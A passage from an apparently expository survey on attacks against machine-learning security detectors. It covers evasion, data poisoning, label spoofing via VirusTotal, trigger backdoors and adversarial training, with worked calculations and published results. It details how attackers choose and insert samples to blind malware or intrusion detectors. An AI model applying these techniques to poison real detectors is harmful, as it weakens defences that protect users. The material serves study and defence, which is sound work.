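*Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes how training samples can leave much of the feature space nearly empty. For example, a feature might take any value from 0 to 65,535, while nearly all the training samples fall within a few narrow ranges. The model has to fit the samples in those ranges, but elsewhere hardly any data determine the verdict, so the boundary could lie almost anywhere. Tian and colleagues found this sparsity in data on Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, and removing the sparse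 regions made detectors more robust. However, they tested attacks on the training data rather than evasion, so their support for this account of evasion is indirect.

Drift adds new gaps. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. A detector with a fixed list of features can't use them. When the researchers gave an ordinary version of their detector every string instead of 10,000 selected ones, its F1 score rose from 42.9% to 48.1%.

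The 85% figure overstates how much drift harms a detector with a fixed list of strings. The 10,000 strings on that list covered 28% of a typical app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period, so the detector could recognize almost as much of a new app as of an old one. Many of the new strings were probably names and addresses that occur in only a few apps.

Drift could also reduce the margins of the malware that a detector still catches, so that a smaller deliberate change would be enough to evade detection. This is plausible but has barely been tested. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that AdvDA and similar methods, which regularly adapt a detector to new malware, had been designed and evaluated only for accuracy on unmodified samples. Evasion doesn't require drift, though, since the botnet detectors failed even against families they had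 been trained on.

### The "features, not bugs" thesis

The broadest version of the argument from training data comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the category but that people don't notice. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let *f*(*x*) be the value of a feature, shifted so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

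E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

which means that on average it points towards the correct label. It is robust if this is still true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps on ordinary images and becomes a liability under attack.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed photographs so that a network mistook them for another category, such as a dog for a cat. They labelled each changed photograph with that wrong category and trained a new network on these photographs alone. Almost all the labels would look wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs from ten categories far more accurately than the 10% expected from guessing. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify unmodified photographs. If different networks learn the same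 patterns, this would also help explain why an attack designed for one network can work on another.

In his reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the changed images learned almost nothing about ordinary ones. Such changes exploit errors in one model rather than useful patterns. He also described a task that had no useful fragile features, yet ordinary training on it still produced a vulnerable classifier. Gabriel Goh raised a different objection, that some robust features could have got into the relabelled photographs and helped the new network. He found that this had happened to some extent in one version of the experiment but couldn't explain the result of another.

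These objections show that useful fragile features don't account for every successful attack, but such features do exist and can make a classifier vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues accepted in their response that both kinds of vulnerability can occur. Their experiment has the same limitation as the botnet test. The ordinary photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so some of the useful patterns may be quirks of that collection.

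Security detectors seem to have both kinds of weakness. Flow duration fits the thesis well because it predicted the labels and was easy to change. The bytes in the MS-DOS header fit Nakkiran's objection better because they did not predict the labels.

### How the two explanations fit together

The geometric calculation used the same limit, ε, for every feature. Real attackers can change some features a lot and others hardly at all, so each feature needs its own limit, εᵢ. The most that an attacker can lower a linear detector's score is then

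ε₁|*w*₁| + ε₂|*w*₂| + … + εₙ|*w*ₙ|,

assuming that the attacker can move every feature in either direction. A malicious sample can evade detection if this sum is larger than its margin. The training data explain why some weights are large, and the attacker's circumstances explain why some limits are large. Ordinary training doesn't take the limits into account, so nothing prevents it from giving the largest weights to the features that are easiest to change.

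The two explanations therefore describe different parts of the same process, and the defences change different terms of the sum. Removing a fragile feature sets its weight to zero. If an attacker can only add features, banning negative weights prevents any addition from lowering the score.

Recent experiments support this combined view. Gimenez and colleagues kept the learning algorithm the same and changed the features, and the share of files that withstood attack rose from zero to 93.5% for the nearest-neighbour model. Herzog and colleagues kept the strings that MalSets reads the same and changed only how it combines them, and the evasion rate fell from 96.5% to zero. Neither experiment completely separates the two causes, because new features also change the shape of the boundary, and banning negative weights also prevents the detector from learning from benign evidence.

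The explanations still lead to different advice in cases like the MS-DOS header. A defender who looked only for features that predict the label and are easy to change would have missed those bytes. Finding them would have required testing how the network responds to values that are rare in the training data.

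## What inserting malicious samples means and how it moves the boundary

An attacker who gets samples into the training data can change the detector itself, which evasion never does. But "inserting malicious samples" can mean four different things:

- Correctly labelled insertion adds malicious samples to the training data, marked malicious.
- Mislabelled insertion adds malicious samples marked benign.
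- Unlabelled insertion adds malicious samples to the data of an anomaly detector, which learns what normal activity looks like and uses no labels.
- Content insertion adds material to one malicious file, message or flow after training, so that the detector misses it.

Content insertion is a form of evasion, like adding ordinary words to spam or benign code to a malicious app. The other three are forms of poisoning.

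Evasion can also turn into poisoning. If antivirus products miss a changed malicious file and a researcher then adds it to a training set as benign, the content insertion becomes a mislabelled insertion.

### A threshold between two averages

Suppose a detector measures a single number for each file and sets its threshold midway between the average of the benign training samples and the average of the malicious ones. If the 100 benign samples average 2 and the 100 malicious samples average 8, the threshold is 5. An attacker then adds 20 samples, so the contamination rate, the share of the training data the attacker supplied, is 20/220, or about 9%.

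If the new samples all have the value 5 and are marked malicious, the malicious average falls to (800 + 100)/120 = 7.5 and the threshold to 4.75. If the same samples are marked benign, the benign average rises to 2.5 and the threshold to 5.25. The table adds two cases. Its detection and false positive rates assume that the values of ordinary benign and malicious files are normally distributed with means of 2 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 1.5.

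| Inserted samples | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 20 at 5, marked malicious | 4.75 | 98.5% | 3.3% |
| 20 at 5, marked benign | 5.25 | 96.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 at 0, marked benign | 4.83 | 98.3% | 2.9% |
| 20 at 20, marked malicious | 6.00 | 90.9% | 0.4% |

The label alone doesn't determine the direction. Malicious samples marked benign raise the detection rate if their value is 0, and correctly labelled ones lower it if their value is 20. In general, adding *k* samples with the value *v* to a class of *n* samples with the average *m* moves the threshold by

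*k*(*v* − *m*) / (2(*n* + *k*)).

A sample raises the threshold if *v* is above *m* and lowers it if *v* is below *m*, where *m* is 8 for samples marked malicious and 2 for samples marked benign. Samples between 2 and 8 therefore lower the threshold if marked malicious and raise it if marked benign. Samples above 8 raise it and samples below 2 lower it, whichever label they have.

In every row where detection rises, false alarms rise too. This detector ranks files by a single number, and their order never changes, so insertion can only move the threshold up or down. If the operator resets the threshold to restore the original false positive rate, the detection rate also returns to 97.7%, whatever the attacker inserted.

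When a classifier uses several features, insertion can do damage that resetting the threshold won't repair. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2024) gives the example of a company that floods people with spam containing a competitor's name. Although every inserted message is correctly labelled as spam, the spam filter learns to associate the name with spam and starts to discard the competitor's real messages.

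Suppose the name originally appears in 10 of 100 legitimate messages and 1 of 100 spam messages, so finding it divides the odds of spam by ten. After the attacker adds 20 spam messages with the name, it appears in 21 of 120 spam messages, or 17.5%, and finding it multiplies the odds by 1.75. The competitor's mail now looks more suspicious to the filter than other legitimate mail. The operator could raise the threshold to let it through, but that would also let through more spam.

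### Insertion without labels

Anomaly detectors have no malicious class to learn from. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple kind that calculates the average *c* of its training data and flags a sample *x* if

‖*x* − *c*‖ > *r*,

where *r* is the radius of the region that counts as normal. With an average of 2 and a radius of 3, such a detector flags values above 5, like the detector in the table, and also values below −1. Adding 20 samples at 5 moves the average to 2.5 and the upper threshold to 5.5. That is twice the shift that the same samples caused when marked benign, because here the threshold moves as far as the average does.

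The detector treats everything in its training data as normal, so the attacker doesn't need a false label, but the samples do have to get into the data. If the detector learns only from samples it has accepted, obvious attacks with a value of 8 change nothing. The attacker then has to use samples that the detector still classifies as normal, and each of them can move the average by at most *r*/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples in the average.

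How many samples this takes depends on how many the detector keeps. In 2006, Nelson and Joseph showed that if the detector keeps every sample, the number grows exponentially with the distance the average has to move. Kloft and Laskov found that it grows only linearly if the detector keeps a fixed number of samples. Starting from 100 samples, moving the average by three radii takes about 1,900 insertions if the detector keeps them all, but 300 if it keeps a fixed number and each new sample replaces one at the average.

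A detector that forgets old data adapts better to legitimate changes in traffic, but an attacker can also shift it faster. Kloft and Laskov prove that limiting the attacker's share of the traffic can cap how far the boundary moves. Without such protection, the damage can be severe. *Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* reports that poisoning reduced the accuracy of another anomaly detector, a one-class support vector machine, to 0.5 in most settings.

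### Influence functions

For detectors with many features, there is a more general formula that estimates what one additional sample does. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took it from classical statistics and applied it to machine learning. Let ŵ be the numbers inside the trained detector, *n* the number of training samples, and ℓ(*z*, *w*) the loss on a sample *z*, which consists of features *x* and a label *y*. Adding *z* to the training data changes ŵ by approximately

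−(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, ŵ).

The loss on some later sample *t* then changes by approximately

−(1/*n*) ∇ℓ(*t*, ŵ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, ŵ).

If *t* is malicious and the result is negative, the new sample makes the detector more confident that *t* is malicious. The formula has three parts:

- ∇ℓ(*z*, ŵ) is the slope of the loss on the inserted sample. It gives the direction in which the sample pulls the detector's numbers and the strength of the pull.
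- *H*, called the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss on the existing data. It measures how strongly those data resist a change in each direction.
- ∇ℓ(*t*, ŵ) measures how much a change in the detector's numbers affects the later sample.

Logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability, makes the roles of label and position easier to see. If *y* is 1 for malicious and −1 for benign, the change in the loss on *t* is approximately

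−(1/*n*) · *y*ₜ*y* · *p*ₜ · *p* · *x*ₜᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*,

where *p* is the probability that the detector gives to the opposite of the inserted sample's label, and *p*ₜ is the same for the later sample. Suppose the detector is 99% sure that an inserted file is malicious. If the file is marked malicious, *p* is 0.01. If it is marked benign, *p* is 0.99 and *y* changes sign, so the file pulls 99 times as hard in the opposite direction. Adding more malware of a kind that the detector already recognises therefore changes it very little, as long as the labels are correct.

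A correct label doesn't guarantee that a sample helps, though. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the 7s in the training data lowered the model's predicted probability that a particular test image of a 7 was a 7. One of them had this effect because it looked very different from the test image. By the same logic, correctly labelled samples from one malware family could make a classifier less likely to detect another.

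Samples have the most influence where the training data contains few others like them. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a model trained on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training data, and three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then made many mistakes about children. In one mistake they examined, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. A handful of inserted samples could similarly determine how a classifier labels a kind of program that is rare in its training data.

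The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. In the threshold example, 20 correctly labelled samples at 20 did more damage than any other insertion in the table, because more distant samples shift an average more. They would barely change a logistic regression model that already gave them a probability close to 1 of being malicious. In a support vector machine, correctly classified samples that are far enough from the boundary don't affect it, since their loss is zero.

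### Where the formula fails

The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single lowest point, a fully trained model and a tiny change to the data. Decision trees don't have a smooth loss, because moving a split point changes nothing until it passes a training sample. The formula therefore doesn't apply directly to random forests or the EMBER model. Neural networks also violate the assumptions, but less badly. For an image network that hadn't finished training, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects of removing single images.

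Even for simple models, the formula is inaccurate when insertions are large. In the threshold example, it predicts that inserting 20 samples at 5, marked malicious, will lower the malicious average by 0.6, but the average falls by only 0.5. For removals, the formula underestimates the change. If the original 100 malicious samples had included 20 at 5, removing them would raise the average by 0.75, but the formula would again predict 0.6.

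Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found similar underestimates on real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data from several logistic regression models, including a spam filter. The formula ranked the groups by effect very well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but it usually underestimated the size of the effect. It is therefore more useful for comparing possible insertions than for predicting how far the detection rate will move. However, they didn't test insertions, and they constructed cases in which the ranking and underestimation patterns don't hold.

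### Careless insertion

An insertion is careless if the attacker ignores the samples' labels, their position in feature space and the model that will be trained on them. For example, an attacker might upload whatever malware is at hand and hope that it confuses a detector. A careful attacker works out which samples would do the most damage, usually by solving an optimisation problem.

In the threshold example, the careless attacker's 20 samples would probably resemble the malware already in the training data and average 8. If all 20 are marked malicious, both averages stay the same, so the threshold does too. If all 20 are marked benign, the threshold rises to 5.5 and the detection rate falls from 97.7% to 95.2%. If 18 are marked malicious and two benign, the threshold rises only to 5.06.

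"Careless" describes how the attacker chose the samples, so a careless insertion can still do harm by luck. It can also raise the detection rate, for example if the samples happen to lie near 5 and get the correct label. The outcome depends heavily on who labels the samples, which is rarely the attacker.

### Who assigns the labels

*BEBP* (2018), a study of poisoning attacks on intrusion detectors, describes the typical inserted sample as one that resembles a malicious sample but has the wrong label. Attackers usually can't assign that label themselves. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that attackers have to design samples that somebody else will label the way the attackers want.

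Sometimes the operator asks users for labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the example of PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or reject its verdicts. A malicious user could gradually poison the detector by repeatedly giving false feedback. For malware in general, though, most labels come from the antivirus products on VirusTotal.

These products often disagree. Ling and colleagues describe two common ways to settle on one label: trusting a single well-regarded product or counting votes. The result of a vote depends on how many products must flag the file. *Maat* (2020) lists studies that called an Android app malicious if at least one, three or four products flagged it, and another that required half of them. If 4 of 62 products flag an app, it is malicious under the first three rules and benign under the last. One research group can therefore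 label an inserted file correctly in its training data while another mislabels the same file.

No fixed number of votes is reliably best. For a set of recent Android apps, *Maat* found that requiring three or four votes gave more accurate labels than requiring one vote or votes from half the products. But the accuracy of these rules fluctuated between July and November 2019, as the products' verdicts changed. VirusTotal also doesn't rescan old files automatically, so a wrong label can persist until somebody requests a new scan. Counting every vote equally ignores that some products are right more often than others, according to research cited in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020).

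### Label spoofing

An attacker can also manipulate the vote. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) calls this label spoofing and demonstrates it with a method named AndroVenom. The method takes harmless Android apps and adds a small file that antivirus products already recognise as malicious. The file doesn't make the apps do anything harmful, and it is placed where common machine-learning detectors don't analyse it. The antivirus products therefore detect known malware, while the features used for training remain those of a benign app.

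This adds benign samples labelled malicious, which is the reverse of mislabelled insertion as defined above. To get malware labelled benign, an attacker would have to make the antivirus products miss it.

In the 2026 journal version, Lan and colleagues report that they uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal. At least one product flagged each app, and on average 13 of 62 did. As a control, the researchers unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding the file, and no product flagged any of these, so the added file must have caused the detections. Thirteen detections are enough to label an app malicious under a rule that requires three or four, but not under one that requires half the products. A stricter rule would have resisted this attack, but it would also have missed real malware that only a minority of products recognise.

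Lan and colleagues only simulated the effect on training, to avoid contaminating VirusTotal's data. They used about 41,000 apps, four-fifths of them for training, and labeled some benign training apps as malicious. The table shows the detection rates of three detectors that use DREBIN's features, at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | No spoofed labels | 1% of training data | 10% | 20% |
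|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% | 46.7% |

Marking benign apps as malicious makes a detector miss more malware. The false labels teach it to give benign apps higher scores, which would cause more false alarms at the old threshold. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% then requires a higher threshold, and more malware falls below it.

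Lan and colleagues conclude that spoofing 1% of the training data can lower performance by 15% when false positives must be very rare. This is a fair warning for some models but not a typical result. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points across ten splits of the data. The boosted trees lost only 1.3 points. The simulation also relabelled apps already in the training data, which removed correct benign examples as well as adding false malicious ones. An attacker who could only add apps might do less damage.

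Far fewer samples are enough to make a detector flag one particular app as malicious. Lan and colleagues simulated slightly different copies of TikTok, all marked malicious. At a false positive rate of 1%, adding five copies, or 0.015% of the training data, made the linear detector and the boosted trees flag the real app in all ten splits. Detection of actual malware hardly changed. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, the linear detector never flagged TikTok, even after 1,000 copies, and the boosted trees needed 500 copies to flag it every time.

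## How carefully chosen insertions lower detection

To choose insertions well, an attacker has to predict what the detector will learn from them, so the attacker's problem includes the defender's training problem.

### Two nested problems

Let *D* be the clean training data and *A* the samples that the attacker adds. Training on both gives the detector

ŵ(*A*) = argmin *L*(*D* ∪ *A*, *w*),

which means the numbers *w* that make the loss on the combined data as small as possible. The attacker looks for the *A* that makes

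*L*(*T*, ŵ(*A*))

as large as possible while keeping |*A*| ≤ η|*D*|. Here *T* is a set of correctly labelled samples that the attacker wants the detector to misclassify, and η limits how many samples the attacker can insert. *BEBP* describes the attacker's goal in nearly the same way, as minimising the detector's performance within such a limit.

The choice of *T* determines what damage the attack does. If *T* contains malicious samples of every kind, the attacker is trying to lower detection in general. *T* can also consist of one malware family, a single file, or all files that carry a hidden marker called a trigger. In these cases the attacker usually wants the loss on all other samples to stay low, so that nobody notices the attack.

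Solving the problem exactly is slow, because the attacker has to train a new detector to test each candidate *A*. If the model is smooth, the influence formula offers a shortcut, since it can estimate how moving an inserted sample slightly would change the loss on *T*. Other attackers replace the nested problem with a simpler one. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, did this to hide a whole malware family. They looked for samples *x* that minimise

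‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²,

where *t* is a malicious file from that family, *b* is a similar benign file, and *f* converts a file into the representation that the model works with. The first term makes *x* resemble the malware in that representation. The second keeps *x* close to the benign file, and β sets the balance between them. The search needs no retraining, but it also can't guarantee that the retrained detector will make the desired mistake.

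### Chosen samples against random ones

The earlier example of a threshold between two averages shows why the placement of inserted samples matters. The benign average is 2, the malicious average is 8 and the threshold is 5. Suppose the operator labels new samples with the current detector and adds those below 5 to the benign training data. Twenty samples spread evenly between 0 and 5 raise the threshold by only 0.04, because they average 2.5 and those below 2 lower it. Twenty samples just below 5 raise it by 0.25, six times as much.

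After retraining, the detector accepts values up to 5.25, so the attacker can place the next twenty samples higher. Five rounds of this raise the threshold to 5.85 and lower the detection rate from 97.7% to 92.4%. Regular retraining therefore helps an attacker who spreads the samples over several rounds, since inserting all 100 at 5 in a single round would raise the threshold only to 5.75 and lower the detection rate to 93.3%.

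*BEBP* applied the same idea to network intrusion detectors. The researchers took samples from the edge of the normal data and shifted them outwards to just inside the decision boundary, where the detector still accepted them as normal. They added these samples to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process.

They also compared this targeted attack with two random ones, using an existing intrusion detector based on a support vector machine. One random attack added the same number of samples as the targeted attack, but used ordinary normal samples instead of chosen ones. The other generated samples with random features and kept those that the detector accepted as normal. The targeted attack lowered the detection rate more than either random attack on all three datasets.

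### Damage to detection in general

The researchers ran their attack for 15 rounds against six models and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the accuracy on Kyoto 2006+, a dataset of traffic from servers and decoy machines at Kyoto University. The last four models are support vector machines with differently shaped boundaries.

| Model | Before | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
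|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 95.4% | 64.8% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 93.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| SVM, linear | 98.9% | 93.0% | 76.3% | 53.8% |
| SVM, radial | 98.2% | 90.7% | 61.4% | 53.6% |
| SVM, sigmoid | 97.3% | 89.8% | 54.6% | 47.9% |
| SVM, polynomial | 93.2% | 86.9% | 41.3% | 41.3% |

Most models started above 95% accuracy and ended near 50%. The polynomial model had the same accuracy after 10 and 15 rounds, which would happen if it had started to classify all traffic as normal. Detection rates also fell sharply on all three datasets.

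This took far more inserted data than the researchers' limit of η = 0.07 suggests, because the insertions accumulate. If each round adds 7% of the current training data, the attacker has supplied 64% of the data by the end. Even if each round adds only 7% of the original normal samples, the attacker's share reaches 24% on KDDCUP99, another of the datasets. After five rounds, when the share could already be 29%, five of the six models were still at least 87% accurate. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can do with months of access to the training data, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a few well-chosen samples. The researchers also carried out the attack only in feature space.

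Wrong labels can lower a classifier's overall accuracy even when they are chosen at random. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam tested this in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023), using 216,352 Windows files, about 65% of them malicious. They reversed the labels of a random 10% and then 20% of the training files in each class, and retrained eight models. The table shows the models' accuracy on unchanged test files.

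| Model | Correct labels | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Linear SVM | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Perceptron | 75.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| Linear model, stochastic gradient descent | 73.0% | 72.4% | 62.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
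| Decision tree | 59.7% | 51.9% | 40.3% |

The multilayer perceptron did better with wrong labels than with correct ones, although Aryal and colleagues conclude that all the models got worse. The linear SVM and the perceptron also did better with 20% of the labels reversed than with 10%.

Some of these models were poor to begin with. The decision tree classified 99.96% of its training files correctly but only 59.7% of the test files, which is worse than flagging every file as malicious. The nearest-neighbour and logistic regression models are the most informative, because they did almost as well on test files as on training files. Both lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of the labels reversed and about 15 points with 20% reversed. These losses are substantial, but causing them required thousands of wrong labels.

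### Damage to one kind of malware

An attacker who only wants to protect certain malware needs far fewer insertions. Apruzzese and colleagues simulated an attacker who is about to release a new variant of a bot. They added 1 to 5 seconds, 1 to 1,024 bytes and 1 to 10 packets to malicious flows from their botnet data. They then labeled some of these altered flows as benign and inserted them into the training data.

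Before the insertion, the detectors recognised the new variant about as well as detectors in other studies recognise new malware. After retraining, they did much worse. But the researchers measured this on the altered flows, so the test doesn't show whether the detectors also became worse at detecting ordinary botnet traffic.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* measured both effects. The researchers simulated how evasion becomes poisoning when a classifier mistakes changed malware for benign files and its labels are used in a new training set. They trained EMBER-type decision-tree models on ordinary files and changed malware, varying both the amount of changed malware and the share of it marked benign. They then tested each model on other changed malware and, separately, on ordinary files.

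In the collection sorted by malware family, the model trained without insertions detected 73.9% of the changed malware. When changed malware labeled benign made up 0.5% of the training data, the model detected only 7.2%. Its F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 both before and after the insertion. With 20% of the training data poisoned this way, the F1 score was still 0.991.

The researchers hadn't optimised these samples for poisoning, but most were already useful for it because they came from tools that modify malware until a detector classifies it as benign. Labelling the samples benign trained the new model to accept the changes those tools typically make.

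The fall from 73.9% to 7.2% may be unusually large because the collection contains few families and many similar files. The unpoisoned model detected only 27.5% of the ordinary malware in the collection sorted by type. A model that has learned such a narrow set of patterns may be easy to mislead about files that differ slightly from them. The experiment also included some faulty samples that the researchers discovered later, though they expect these to have little effect on the results. In the collection sorted by type, the model missed 72.9% of the changed malware even without poisoning, so poisoning could not lower detection nearly as much.

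Shapira and colleagues tried to hide whole malware families in EMBER's data. They selected the 234 families with at least 100 files each and poisoned the training data against one family at a time. With 1% of the data poisoned, the decision-tree model's average detection rate for the chosen family fell from 95% to 47%. It fell to 39% if the training data contained no correctly labelled files from that family. The same share of Lan and colleagues' spoofed labels, which weren't aimed at any particular malware, lowered detection by at most two percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate.

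However, this attack also lowered the model's overall accuracy from 98% to 95%, which an operator might notice. Poisoning 8% of the data lowered it below 90%. This attack, too, took place only in feature space, so it may overstate what an attacker could achieve with real files.

### Hidden triggers and single files

Shapira and colleagues then designed an attack that does less collateral damage. They added the same harmless marker, or trigger, to many benign files in the training data and left the files correctly labeled. The retrained detector learned to associate the trigger with benign files. When they added the trigger to a malicious file, the file still worked and the detector let it through. The detector treated malware without the trigger much as it had before the attack.

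The table gives the average results for 23,400 malicious files, each of which the researchers attacked separately.

| Detection rate of the chosen files | Trees: data poisoned | Trees: overall accuracy | Neural network: data poisoned | Neural network: overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0% | 97.87% | 0% | 95.72% |
| At most 50% | 4.1% | 97.85% | 3.7% | 95.42% |
| At most 20% | 6.3% | 97.54% | 5.2% | 95.26% |
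| 0% | 8.7% | 97.12% | 7.5% | 94.91% |

The researchers repeated the attack with real copies of the WannaCry ransomware, poisoning 8% of the training data. Both models detected these files before the attack but missed them afterwards.

According to the paper's abstract, detection fell from 99.23% to 0%. In the body, however, 99.23% is the success rate of a defence against attacks on whole families, so the original detection rate of the chosen files is unclear.

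Placement matters in this attack too. Putting the trigger in the benign files most similar to the chosen malware worked much better than putting it in random benign files, although random files could still be enough. Checking labels wouldn't expose the attack in either case, because the inserted files really are benign.

Hiding a single file can take far fewer insertions if the attacker can get the inserted samples mislabeled. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a form of label spoofing that aims to get malware labeled benign and benign files labeled malicious. A detector trained on many slightly altered, mislabeled copies of a file learns to misclassify the original.

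They tested this on eight detectors, including MalConv and an EMBER-type model, and attacked 30 malicious and 30 benign files at once. Thirteen antivirus products supplied the labels, and a file counted as benign only if none of them flagged it. The table gives average success rates across the eight detectors.

| Copies inserted per file | Share of training data, all 60 files | Malicious files passed as benign | Benign files flagged as malicious |
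|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 83.7% | 80.4% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 96.7% | 87.5% |

In the attacks by Yang and colleagues, 100 altered copies of each file made up 0.06% of the training data, and the copies for all 60 files together made up 3.7%. The authors emphasise the smaller figure. Their tests with a single file are better evidence that this share is enough to make detectors miss a file. A hundred altered copies of one WannaCry file made all eight detectors miss the original. The detectors' average F1 score on ordinary test files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points in every experiment.

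Such attacks barely change overall scores, which average over many files. EMBER's test set has 200,000 files, so missing one more lowers accuracy by 0.0005 percentage points, and missing every file in a family of 100 lowers it by 0.05 points. An attack with a trigger needn't affect the score at all, because the trigger appears only in files the attacker creates, and the test set contains none of them.

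Testing each family separately can expose an attack on a whole family. Shapira and colleagues tested 20 files from each family before and after retraining and raised an alarm if accuracy on any family fell by more than 20 percentage points. With the decision-tree model, this caught 99.23% of attacks on families but almost none of those on single files. Lowering the limit to 5 points caught 73% of the single-file attacks but also raised a false alarm in 70% of the cases without an attack.

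### Whether attackers can reach the training data

All these experiments assume that the attacker's samples end up in the training data. One could object that companies guard their data, so few outsiders can write to it. *BEBP* acknowledges that this data is hard to alter, and Aryal and colleagues consider direct access unlikely in most cases.

The objection is strong against the botnet experiment, in which the attacker has full access to the server that stores the training data. An attacker who has already broken into this server may not need such an attack, as Apruzzese and colleagues say of intruders who can modify a detector.

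Attackers may be able to insert samples into a malware detector's training data without breaking in, because security companies constantly collect new files from public sources such as VirusTotal. Anyone can submit a file there, and subscribers can download files together with the antivirus verdicts. Yang and colleagues point out that the builders of several widely used research datasets besides EMBER also relied on antivirus verdicts. An attacker can therefore offer samples to many detector developers at once without knowing who they are or which models they use. Spam filters that learn from user reports have a similar weakness, since attackers can submit false reports.

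Submitting a file gives an attacker much less control than writing to a database, because the developer chooses which files to collect and antivirus products determine the labels. Yang and colleagues tested whether altering files could change their labels on VirusTotal itself. Their changes to 30 harmless programs raised the average number of products that flagged them from 0 to 25.9, enough for many developers to label them malicious. Changes to 30 malicious files lowered the average from 52.4 to 29.4, so most developers would still have labelled them malicious. The researchers assumed, but didn't test, that developers would collect the altered files.

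The number of files needed is another obstacle. Poisoning 8.7% of EMBER's 600,000 training files takes about 52,000 files, and Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success against commercial detectors would take a few million. They suggest that an attacker could upload them through a botnet or hide the trigger in a popular software library, so that other people's programs spread it. They consider this feasible for a large company or a state. The attack with 100 copies per file seems to need far fewer files, but Yang and colleagues trained on only about 170,000 files, and the same 100 copies might have less effect in a company's much larger collection.

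Public data sources are less useful to someone attacking a network detector, because the training data usually comes from the company's own traffic. An intruder who controls one machine can add flows to that traffic but can't label them benign. The attack in *BEBP* overcomes this only if the operator, when retraining the detector, labels as benign whatever traffic the current version accepts.

None of these experiments poisoned a detector in commercial use. Aryal and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks in 2016, as a real case of poisoning, but Tay wasn't a security detector.

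## When inserted malicious samples raise detection, and why

Defenders sometimes insert correctly labeled malicious samples into the training data to teach a detector to recognize modified malware. This often improves detection of the kinds of changes included in the training. In a few experiments, samples meant to poison a detector have also improved it. These accidental gains are rare, mostly small and often hard to distinguish from chance, so the published results don't show that careless insertion generally helps the defender.

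### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a detector on altered malicious samples with the correct label. The earlier example of connection duration shows how it works. The predicted probability that a botnet flow was malicious fell from 90.5% to 20.9% when the bot kept the connection open for another second.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 botnet flows, and the defender adds 500 lengthened ones, labeled malicious. The share of botnet flows that are long rises from 10% to 40%, so a long duration now halves the odds that a flow is malicious instead of dividing them by eight. If the detector's prior probability that a flow is malicious stays at 15%, the lengthened flow's probability rises to 51.4%, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

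This lowers the unchanged short flow's score from 90.5% to 86.4%, which hardly matters here. But a legitimate long flow with the same other features now also scores 51.4% and sets off a false alarm. Apruzzese and colleagues note that most defences against such attacks can worsen a detector's ordinary performance, typically by raising its false positive rate.

The researchers tried adversarial training on their three botnet detectors by adding some of the flows they had lengthened and padded by hand to the training data, marking them malicious, and retraining. The evasion attack was then less effective. They don't say whether they removed the added flows from the test data, so part of the improvement may come from testing on flows used in training.

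In their poisoning experiment, similar flows marked benign had the opposite effect, so the label made the difference between a defence and an attack.

### How adversarial training can go wrong

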